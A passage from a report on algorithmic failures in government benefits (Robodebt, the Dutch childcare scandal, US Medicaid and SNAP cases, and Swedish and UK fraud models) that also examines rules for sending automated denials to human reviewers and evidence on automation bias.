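She owes nothing, but the division has moved half of her wages into fortnights when she was out of work. Averaging gives the right answer only for someone with steady pay, which few of the people the scheme targeted had. The ANU Reporter explains that Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analyzed government data for the later public inquiry and found that almost nobody with earnings earned a completely stable amount. In The Conversation, Whiteford adds that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

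The worker could clear herself by producing payslips, but the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement, noted that people often had great difficulty finding years-old payslips, bank statements and letters from former employers. If they sent too little, the department treated the average as what they had actually earned. It could then take the money from their tax refunds or bank accounts.

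The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count debts with no legal basis, but some of these people did owe money. When officials later recalculated some of the debts from real payslips, they found that the person owed at least as much as the government had taken. Another group in the lawsuit had sent in payslips after receiving a Robodebt letter, and their debts were valid from the start. No court had to work out how many of the 433,000 owed nothing, because a debt based on averaging alone was invalid whether or not the person owed money.

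In 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 ministers received a document saying that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing it.

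### How claimants won while Robodebt carried on

People who received a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. The Canberra Times reports that the public inquiry counted 431 cases, starting in 2016, in which the tribunal rejected a debt because it relied on averaging. (The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's remarks, gives 424.) The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but the inquiry found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. Across both groups, the government lost about four in five cases.

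The government could lose every appeal and still keep the scheme, because each ruling settled only the debt in front of the tribunal. First-tier hearings were private and the decisions unpublished, so lawyers could not cite them in later cases and journalists could not count them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that raising debts by averaging income was unlawful, and he made four more such rulings that year. The government could have challenged them at the tribunal's second tier, where the outcome would have been public. Instead it accepted each loss but rejected the reasoning, and kept averaging other claimants' income.

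Murphy counted about 29 rulings against averaging by the end of May 2017, and concluded that the government could have spared people much of the hardship by following or appealing them. The 431 losses were also easy to absorb because they amounted to about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt.

The rulings do not seem to have reached the people in the department who needed them. The New Daily (2023) reported that a manager of the appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read a key tribunal decision, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a poor excuse for missing a decision that concerned the legality of the whole scheme, but it suggests why a department needs someone whose job is to look for patterns in the cases it loses.

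Other checks failed as well. Public criticism was loud by the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigators. Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017 and was not renewed. The public inquiry found too little evidence to infer that this was meant to prevent scrutiny. Carney was then free to criticize the scheme publicly, and did so in a 2018 article. The article and another tribunal ruling prompted Social Services to seek outside legal advice, and the lawyers' draft advice in August 2018 was that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalized the advice or acted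 on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI and algorithms in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* and found that institutions commonly respond by restricting challenges, avoiding scrutiny or making concessions to delay reform. The government did all three in Robodebt by conceding cases one at a time. Deanna Amato's case ended this pattern because the government could not concede it quietly. In November 2019, after a class action had been filed and the Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the method broke the law, the government agreed in the Federal Court that a debt against her was invalid. That month it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone.

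The government then canceled the debts and had refunded A$707.9 million by the 2021 settlement. The settlement added A$112 million, mostly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. At that stage Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

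In June 2026 another Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Most people who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. This settlement is the first to cover people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt debt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to make the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Ministers had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

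The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people it investigated. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions and that the department bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention.

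### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid pays for home aides who help people with disabilities wash, dress and eat. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that used answers to a long questionnaire to sort people into tiers, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, though her condition had not improved.

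Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that two mistakes came to light after Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. The company that installed the software had used a version that failed to account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, usually too few. But many other cuts happened because the algorithm gave people the hours its designers had intended for their tier, so fixing the bugs would not have reversed those cuts.

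The lawsuit succeeded in May 2018, when a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public and invited comments. The court therefore did not have to decide how many hours anyone needed. Arkansas moved to a different assessment system the following year.

In 2011 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, some by as much as 30%. The state used a spreadsheet formula built from past records and at first refused to reveal the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in January 2012 on behalf of a group that grew to about 4,000 people. After a court ordered the state to disclose the formula, the ACLU's experts found that its designers had discarded about two-thirds of the records because of errors and gaps, and built the formula on the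 rest. In 2016, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ruled that the budgets were arbitrary and that the state had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. A settlement the next year required a new method for setting the budgets.

Idaho is the closest of the American cases to learned bias, because its formula was fitted to data. But the failure was more basic than anything in the previous section, because nobody had checked that the data was good enough for this.

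### The Medicaid renewals of 2023

During the COVID-19 pandemic, states kept almost everyone enrolled in Medicaid. When that protection ended in April 2023, they began checking the eligibility of more than 90 million people. Federal rules require a state to try an automatic renewal first, using data it already holds, such as wage records, and to send the person a form only if that fails.

In many states the software tested whole households for automatic renewal when it should have tested each person. Children qualify at much higher incomes than adults, so a family's income could be too high for the parents but well within the limit for their children. The state could have renewed the children's coverage from its own data, but because the parents failed the test, the software sent the whole family a form. If the family did not return it, often because they had moved or assumed it concerned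 only the parents, the children lost their coverage too, through a procedural denial.

CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state about the problem on August 30, 2023, five months after the renewals began. Three weeks later it announced that 29 states and Washington, DC, had made the mistake and that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain their coverage. It also told those states to stop removing affected people until they had fixed their systems. This remedy came much faster than Robodebt's. The regulator could order every state to check for one specific fault, and nobody had to prove their own case first. Regaining coverage did not make up for any medical care or medicine that families had gone without in the meantime.

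### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case combined a harsh rule with a biased model. The tax authority pays parents an allowance toward childcare, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire year's allowance. A family that had received €8,000 and could not account for €500 of its own contribution could owe the full €8,000. Officials also treated minor paperwork errors as signs of fraud, and often refused to let the families who made them repay in affordable installments.

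In Australia, the government could ignore tribunal rulings against it. Dutch appeals failed for a different reason: judges thought the law required the all-or-nothing rule, and appeals don't expose a bad rule when judges believe that. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the rule for years, so parents lost. It changed its position only in October 2019.

From 2013, the authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. An official then reviewed the high-scoring applications without learning why the model had picked them. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the authority €2.75 million.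 The model did not create the all-or-nothing rule, but it made people without Dutch nationality more likely to face it. (This model was separate from SyRI, a Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court halted in 2020.)

The lawyer Eva González Pérez, several members of parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the affair for years. The national ombudsman criticized the authority's treatment of one group of families in 2017. In its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021. Victims receive at least €30,000 each. By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, compared with an early estimate of about 26,000.

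### Measured differences in Sweden and the United Kingdom

No single rule explains the Swedish and British cases. Both concern models that only select claims for investigation.

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning from 2013 to flag suspicious claims for the benefit parents receive when they stay home with a sick child. In 2018 the government's Social Insurance Inspectorate concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* later obtained the inspectorate's data, which covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had selected in 2017 and about 1,000 selected at random. In November 2024 they reported that the model was more likely to select women, people with foreign backgrounds, people with low incomes and people without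 a degree. Members of these groups who had done nothing wrong were also more likely to face an investigation.

The random cases make this evidence strong because they show how often each group actually made mistakes. Without them, the agency could have argued that the model selected more women only because women made more mistakes on their claims. *Computer Weekly* reported in November 2025 that the agency had stopped using the model, after Sweden's data protection authority began examining it.

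The British evidence is more limited. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular one. The department's assessment from February 2024 found statistically significant differences in how the model selected people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in December 2024, when *The Guardian* reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The released version hid which age groups and nationalities the model over-selected and by how much. The department had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion.

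A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but significance doesn't show how large the difference is or whether the extra suspicion was justified. The department, which was still using the model, said it saw no immediate concern about discrimination because a person always makes the final decision on payment. That defense depends on how well those people check the model's selections and whether an innocent claimant can afford to wait while they do.

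### How long discovery took

People affected by a wrong rule often noticed it within months because they knew what they had earned or how much care they needed. Some found a lawyer or a judge who would listen. In Sweden and the UK, the differences between groups became visible only when someone compared many cases at once. In the table, "discovery" means the first documented finding or legal challenge, and the last column shows how long each system kept running afterwards.

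| Case | Main cause | In use from | Source of discovery | Time to discovery | When use ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho care budgets | Formula built on poor data | 2011 | Recipients and ACLU lawyers | About 6 months | Struck down in 2016 |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules, no human check | October 2013 | Appeal judges | 6 to 9 months | August 2015 |
| Robodebt | Unlawful averaging rule | July 2015 | Tribunal members | 6 to 18 months | November 2019 |
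| Arkansas care hours | Fixed tiers and coding errors | 2016 | Recipients and legal aid lawyers | Under a year | Struck down in 2018 |
| Medicaid renewals | Test applied to households | April 2023 | Federal regulator | 5 months | States began fixes in late 2023 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | All-or-nothing rule, plus a learned risk model | About 2005 (rule), 2013 (model) | Parents' lawyer, then the ombudsman | Up to 12 years | 2019 (rule) |
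| Swedish parental benefit | Learned differences between groups | 2013 | Government inspectorate | About 5 years | By November 2025 |
| UK Universal Credit advances | Learned differences between groups | About 2022 | The department's own assessment | About 2 years | Still in use in December 2024 |

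## Which cases should go to a person?

An escalation rule can depend on the outcome, the model's uncertainty, the reviewer's likely accuracy, the quality of the reason, the harm at stake or a random draw. In the running example, the agency's software would refuse 225,000 claims a year, of which 25,000 come from eligible people, including 6,000 from people with two surnames. The rules differ greatly in how many of those 6,000 claims a reviewer would see.

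### Sending every denial

Approve-only automation sends all 6,000 to a reviewer, because a person decides every claim that the software would refuse, however confident the model is.

The rule also lets an agency use a stricter cut-off. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, software that refused every claim scoring above 50 caught 90 of the 100 ineligible claims but also refused 180 eligible people. If a competent reviewer decides those 270 cases instead, most of the 180 get their benefit and the agency still stops most of the 90. This takes 270 reviews, compared with 49 at a cut-off of 90.

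### Sending the uncertain cases

A cheaper rule sends a person only the cases in which the model is unsure. Researchers call this selective classification, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces it to a "reject option" that Chow proposed in 1970. For a claim x, the rule is:

Let the software decide if v(x) ≥ τ. Otherwise, send the claim to a person.

Here v(x) is the model's confidence in its output and τ is the threshold. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as the share of cases that the software decides, and selective risk as its average error on those cases. The threshold trades one off against the other. To get 80% coverage, an agency runs the model on claims that were not in its training data and sets τ at the 20th percentile of confidence.

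An agency can also derive the threshold from costs. If p is the probability that a denial is correct, L the cost of a wrongful denial and r the cost of a review, and the reviewer would catch the mistake, a review is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × L > r

If a review costs $20 and a wrongful denial does $1,000 of harm, a person should review every denial with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

Both versions depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong, and a biased model often isn't. A claimant with two surnames whose wage record lists only one may look like past claimants who hid a job, especially if the training files record earlier cases of the same mistake as correct refusals. Suppose the agency reviews the 20% of denials in which the model is least confident, or 45,000 a year. If the model is confident in 80% of the 6,000 wrongful denials of people with two surnames, only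 1,200 reach a person. A random sample of 45,000 denials would include about as many.

The rule may work much better for everyone else. If 60% of the other 19,000 wrongful denials reach a person, and reviewers correct every mistake they see, the error rate for other eligible people falls from 2% to 0.8%. For people with two surnames it falls only from 12% to 9.6%. They would go from being six times as likely as others to lose a benefit wrongly to being twelve times as likely.

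Checking the model's confidence scores against results may not expose this. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 89% of the time when its confidence is 89%. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that a model can be calibrated for a whole population but not for the groups within it. In the running example, 88.9% of all denials are correct, so a model with 88.9% confidence in each one would be calibrated across denials, even though only 62.5% of its denials of people with two surnames are correct.

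### Evidence that confidence rules widen gaps

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, used five sets of images and text to test models that skip cases when their confidence is low. As the models skipped more cases, average accuracy rose on all five sets, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or even lost accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, skipping the half of cases with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. In a test of identifying hair color in photographs, the worst-off group's accuracy fell as the model skipped more cases.

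Sending low-confidence cases to a person can lower a model's accuracy on the cases it still decides, because this removes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about 60 of 100 people in a group, but has high confidence in only 20 of the 60 right answers and in 30 of the 40 wrong ones. If it decides only the high-confidence cases, it gets 20 of 50 right, and its accuracy for the group drops from 60% to 40%.

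One of the five tests, on chest X-rays, shows where such confident mistakes come from. The model had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so models can learn to look for the tube instead. They then do badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. A benefits model that treats a surname mismatch as a sign of fraud has learned the same kind of shortcut.

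These models are much older than today's, and none of them decided benefit claims, but a later study found a similar result. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods for estimating uncertainty, finds that letting models abstain lowers their error rate but doesn't reduce the imbalance in outcomes between groups.

Some groups instead have too many cases sent to a person, because a model's predictions are often uncertain for people who are rare in its training data. Sargeant and colleagues point out that members of under-represented groups may then wait longer for a manual decision, and get a less consistent one, than other people in similar circumstances. An agency therefore can't assume that a group is treated fairly just because many, or few, of its cases reach a person.

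### Attempts to repair the rule

Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group from the start. Skipping uncertain cases then improved accuracy for each group. But the training method needs a record of who belongs to which group, so an agency that has never recorded which claimants have two surnames can't use it to protect them.

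Lenders and colleagues add a fairness check, so that a prediction can go to a person even when the model is confident. Their system looks for combinations of characteristics with unusual results. In their example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of other people with one. When a new case falls into such a group, the system finds the people most similar to that person inside and outside a favored reference group, and compares how often each set got a good outcome. The system treats the prediction as unfair if the difference exceeds a set limit.

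A person then reviews predictions that seem fair but are uncertain, and those that seem unfair but have high confidence scores. The reviewer sees which comparison caused the concern, which is more useful than a low confidence score. The system automatically reverses predictions that are both unfair and uncertain. A benefits agency would have to restrict that step, because reversing an approval for someone in a favored group would produce a denial that nobody had reviewed. The comparison also relies on past outcomes, so it could miss a bias that affected all the similar cases.

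*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* focuses on small groups. It criticizes confidence rules for declining to make predictions about people merely because the data contains few like them. It proposes using evidence from broader groups to decide these cases, and abstaining only when the evidence leaves no consistent prediction.

Under the usual approach, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the reviewer decides without it. Sargeant and colleagues would instead use "selective friction", in which the reviewer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. They argue that this is easier to defend under UK discrimination law because everyone keeps access to the same information, but they don't know whether it leads to better decisions. The flag wouldn't help with the 4,800 confident mistakes in the running example, because it marks only uncertain predictions.

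### Learning to defer

A model may be unsure about a case that a reviewer would find just as hard, in which case escalation wastes the reviewer's time. Systems that learn to defer therefore estimate the reviewer's accuracy as well as the model's. In its basic form, the rule is:

Send the claim to a person if P(reviewer is right | x) − c > P(model is right | x)

The two probabilities are for claims like x, and c is the gain in accuracy needed to justify the reviewer's time. If reviewers are right 85% of the time on a type of claim and c is 5 percentage points, the software should decide the claim only if its accuracy on that type is at least 80%.

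This rule makes better use of staff when both estimates are good. It can send a reviewer the cases a phone call would settle and keep those where the reviewer would only reread the same database. But it is as vulnerable to biased confidence as the simpler rule. Because the software assigns 88.9% confidence to every denial, it keeps the claims from people with two surnames. If it used its true accuracy of 62.5% on those denials, it would send them all to a person.

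An agency must also train the system on past claims for which it knows the model's output, the reviewer's decision and the correct answer. It rarely knows the correct answer for people it refused. If it treats the final decision in the file as correct, the software and any reviewer who approved its mistakes will both seem highly accurate.

### Denials without a checkable reason

Another rule escalates low-explainability cases, so it looks at the reason for a denial instead of the model's confidence. An agency needs a test for such cases that staff or software can apply the same way each time. A workable one has four conditions:

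1. The denial names the eligibility requirement that the claimant failed.
2. It identifies the record that shows this, and the record covers the right person and the right period.
3. Correcting that fact in the file and running the software again changes the result.
4. The claimant could confirm or disprove the fact with an ordinary document, such as a payslip or a doctor's note.

A denial that fails any condition goes to a person. A denial based on a fraud score of 87 fails the first, since no program makes a low score an eligibility requirement. Robodebt would have failed the second because the law based payments on what people earned each fortnight, and the department had only an annual total. A denial fails the third if a language model produces a plausible explanation unrelated to its actual output.

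Even software built from explicit legal rules may wrongly deny people benefits. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that a Dutch city uses to apply the written law on welfare eligibility. Legal experts check how its designers have turned the law into rules, and caseworkers make the final decision. City staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups who mapped the system still identified wrongful refusals, and people's inability to contest them, as hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal.

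A clear reason can also be false. Software that applied the test might pass the surname denials, since each would cite a real requirement, a real wage record and a fact that payslips could disprove. The error is in matching the record to the claimant, and the software would repeat it when checking the second condition. The test is good at stopping denials that nobody could defend, but an agency needs another rule to find denials that are well documented but wrong.

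### Severity and chance

The cost formula suggests reviewing more cases when a wrongful denial would do more harm. A $20 review is worthwhile at a 2% chance of error if a wrongful denial would do $1,000 of harm, but at only a 0.1% chance if it would do $20,000. For home care, essential medicine or a family's only income, this means reviewing nearly every denial. The agency can set these categories in advance, so the rule doesn't have to depend on the model's confidence.

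US food aid already separates cases by urgency. States must normally provide benefits to eligible applicants within 30 days, or within seven days for some people with very low incomes. Missouri's automatic dialer tried to reach these urgent applicants on two days and everyone else on one. But the state's appointment system gave out slots in the order people requested them, regardless of upcoming deadlines.

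Random escalation sends a person a fixed share of denials, regardless of the model's confidence or how strong the reason looks. If the agency randomly selects 2% of its denials, reviewers see about 4,500 a year. About 320 of these would be denials of people with two surnames, 120 of them wrong, and about 4,180 would be denials of others, 380 of them wrong. The difference between error rates of 37.5% and 9.1% would be easy to see, provided somebody recorded the surnames. Random escalation corrects only one wrongful denial in 50, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the other rules work.

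### How many reviewers

If each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing all 225,000 denials takes 75,000 hours a year. A full-time employee has perhaps 1,600 working hours after holidays, training and sick leave, so the agency needs about 47 reviewers. The table compares this with the narrower rules. It assumes that serious cases are no more likely than others to contain mistakes, and it counts all wrongful denials that reach a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer corrects them.

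| Denials sent to a person | Reviews a year | Full-time reviewers | Wrongful denials seen | Of which, two surnames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 225,000 | 47 | 25,000 | 6,000 |
| Least confident 20% | 45,000 | 9 | 12,600 | 1,200 |
| Most harmful 10% | 22,500 | 5 | 2,500 | 600 |
| Random 2% | 4,500 | 1 | 500 | 120 |

Overall, the confidence rule finds half of the wrongful denials with a fifth of the staff, but it finds only a fifth of those affecting people with two surnames.

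An agency with ten reviewers could still say that a person decides every denial, but each decision would get just over four minutes. Even 47 reviewers are enough only if claims arrive at a steady rate. If a recession raised proposed denials by 20%, the agency would end the year with about 44,000 unreviewed cases, or ten weeks of work for the whole team. The outcome of those cases would depend on what the system does when a case isn't reviewed in time.

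### When the queue produces the denial

Applicants for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food aid program, must complete an interview, and Missouri conducted most of these through a call center. In its May 2024 ruling in *Holmes v. Knodell*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri found that the state's software automatically denied any application that had no interview after 30 days, no matter how often the applicant had called. In effect, the state required a person to handle every case and denied applicants when no one did.

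Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer and lung disease, applied in January 2022. On one call she was behind 472 people in the queue and waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day she was behind 692. The state denied her application in February because she had not completed an interview. It interviewed her and then gave her benefits only after she sued.

The phone system made the shortage worse for some callers. When the queue was long and a caller seemed unlikely to get through before closing time, it played a message and hung up. In the first half of 2023 the lines were open until 6 p.m., but the system routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m. In July 2023 it turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. Callers could book an appointment by phone only after entering the queue, so those turned away never heard that option. The state denied almost 60,000 applications and renewals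 in 2023 because no interview had been completed.

Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, used call data from the lawsuit to model how this happens. People who need food call again after hanging up, so a long wait today adds to tomorrow's calls. Most models of call centers assume that a caller who hangs up never calls back, so hanging up only shortens the queue. At one center with 52 staff and about 2,930 calls a day, the researchers estimate that only about 620 calls came from new applicants and the rest from people redialing, following up or renewing their benefits.

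When such a center is overloaded, their model gives a simple equation for the number of applicants who give up for good each day:

Applicants lost = λ − c × μ₊ × γ ÷ (γ + δ)

Here λ is the number of new applicants a day, c the number of employees, and μ₊ the number of successful interviews each completes a day. Recipients leave the program at rate γ and return for a renewal interview at rate δ, so the last fraction is the share of interview capacity left for newcomers. Suppose 600 people apply each day, 50 employees each complete 16 successful interviews, and half of that capacity goes to renewals. The center can then serve 400 newcomers a day and loses the other 200. Ten more employees would cut the loss to 120 a day. Requiring renewals half as often instead would cut it to about 67.

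The equation does not include how persistent callers are. Someone who redials all day may get through, but takes another applicant's place. Daw and colleagues treat the number lost as a minimum for procedural denials, because some people who keep calling will still miss the 30-day deadline.

Missouri had 200 to 300 call center staff with various duties and estimated that it needed about 400 working only on interview calls to answer 80% of them within two minutes. The standard staffing formula can set staffing targets too low because it ignores redialing. The 52-person center would need 125 employees under that formula, and 194 under the new model, to bring its average wait below a minute. At two of the other three centers, the formulas differed by less than 7%. By the model's estimate, Missouri could also have reached its target without hiring anyone by making calls 75% shorter or by renewing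 benefits once a year instead of every six months. The model's absolute figures are rough because the researchers had to assume how often people redial, but the comparison between remedies is more reliable.

The same loop could easily form around human review of automated denials. While people wait for a decision, they phone to ask about it, send documents twice or file a new claim, and each contact takes time away from the reviews.

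In a second order, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri (2025) found no progress. In March 2025, 48.22% of rejections were solely for a missed interview. (The court described this as a share of applications, but the monthly reports behind it track a share of denials.) The judge told the state to bring such rejections below 20% of applications and to keep waits under 20 minutes for 90% of callers. The order also barred the state from denying anyone who had made "reasonable attempts" to interview. An applicant could meet this standard with two calls that the system turned away, two waits of more than 15 minutes, a logged office visit or a booked appointment. The state could check most of these in its own phone and visit records, which made the rule practical.

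By September 2025, 37% of denials were due only to a missed interview, according to NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a press release from lawyers for the applicants. In August 2026 a federal appeals court canceled the order that set the targets and sent the case back, because the judge had not first considered whether an ordinary legal remedy would be enough. The court also said the order was too broad because it covered every applicant in the state, not just those who had sued (Shepherd, 2026). But it upheld the finding that Missouri had violated the constitutional rights of Holmes and another applicant, and it held that a hearing after the denial is not enough when people need the benefit to eat.

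### What approve-only automation costs

Forty-seven reviewers at $80,000 each would cost the agency about $3.8 million a year. That is about $150 per wrongful denial if they catch all 25,000, or $300 if they catch half. For most benefits, either amount is probably less than the eligible person would have lost.

Delay is a more serious objection, because a new applicant who waits two months for a reviewer gets no benefit in the meantime. Human review also turns the bias into a delay rather than removing it. In the running example, 12% of eligible people with two surnames would wait for a review, compared with 2% of everyone else. Those who wait are still better off than if the software had refused them outright.

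When a deadline passes, an agency can reduce that harm by continuing to pay existing recipients until a person has decided and by giving new applicants a provisional payment. Some of that money will go to ineligible people. Suppose 40,000 of the 200,000 correct denials each year would end existing payments of $100 a week. A two-week review would then cost $8 million in extra payments, twice as much as the reviewers. Hiring enough reviewers to keep up is a better way to limit that cost than letting the software deny people when reviews run late.

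Because nobody reviews approvals, people can also win wrongful awards by learning which claims the software approves and writing theirs to match. An agency can limit this by checking a random sample of approvals after payment. Federal food aid officials already sample case files for payment errors, as Daw and colleagues note, although those checks don't cover eligible people who never completed the application.

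A shortage of reviewers can increase wrongful awards as well. Each proposed denial needs a review, so a manager can shrink a backlog by raising the cut-off. In the example with 1,000 claims, moving the cut-off from 50 to 90 reduces reviews from 270 to 49 but increases wrongful awards from 10 to 60. Letting the software issue the denials with the highest confidence without review would save as much time, but it would hide most of the mistakes about people with two surnames. Wrongful awards are the safer error here because an agency can find them later by checking the people it paid.

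## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

The staffing figures above show how many wrongful denials would reach a reviewer, but not how many the reviewer would correct. Experiments and insurance records suggest that people often confirm a machine's mistakes. They correct more of them when they have information the machine lacks and the time and authority to act on it.

### What oversight policies take for granted

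Many governments allow decision software on the condition that a person oversees it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals that set such conditions. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as does Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Fourteen stress that officials must be free to depart from the software's advice. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

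Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Rules against "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because an agency only has to add a person who clicks "confirm". Reviewers who are free to disagree with the software don't necessarily make better decisions. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so detained more people. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted the software too much, judging a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

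The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors blame the junior employee who signed off on the decision. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before using the software.

Most of the evidence for Green's first objection is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Nobody can look up the answer yet, so a judge with the same file as the software has little basis for correcting it. A benefits reviewer can often settle the question by asking for a document such as a payslip, so the objection is weaker for benefits, as long as reviewers have time to ask.

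### Experiments on automation bias

In the classic experiment on automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. A benefits reviewer makes the second kind of mistake by confirming a denial that the claimant's documents show is wrong.

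A machine's mistakes can also mislead experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggested ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

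More recent experiments with language models have found the same pattern. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who got correct advice. The study had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

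Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant's answers were right. In the first of three experiments, compared with an unaided group, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when the assistant was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even after errors. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the harm from wrong advice.

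A written explanation may not help reviewers notice mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This is a particular concern with language models because they can write a fluent justification for almost any denial.

It would be a mistake for agencies to remove the human reviewer because of these experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A benefits reviewer is most likely to outperform the software when they can get facts it lacks, for example by phoning an employer.

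### Officials and caseworkers

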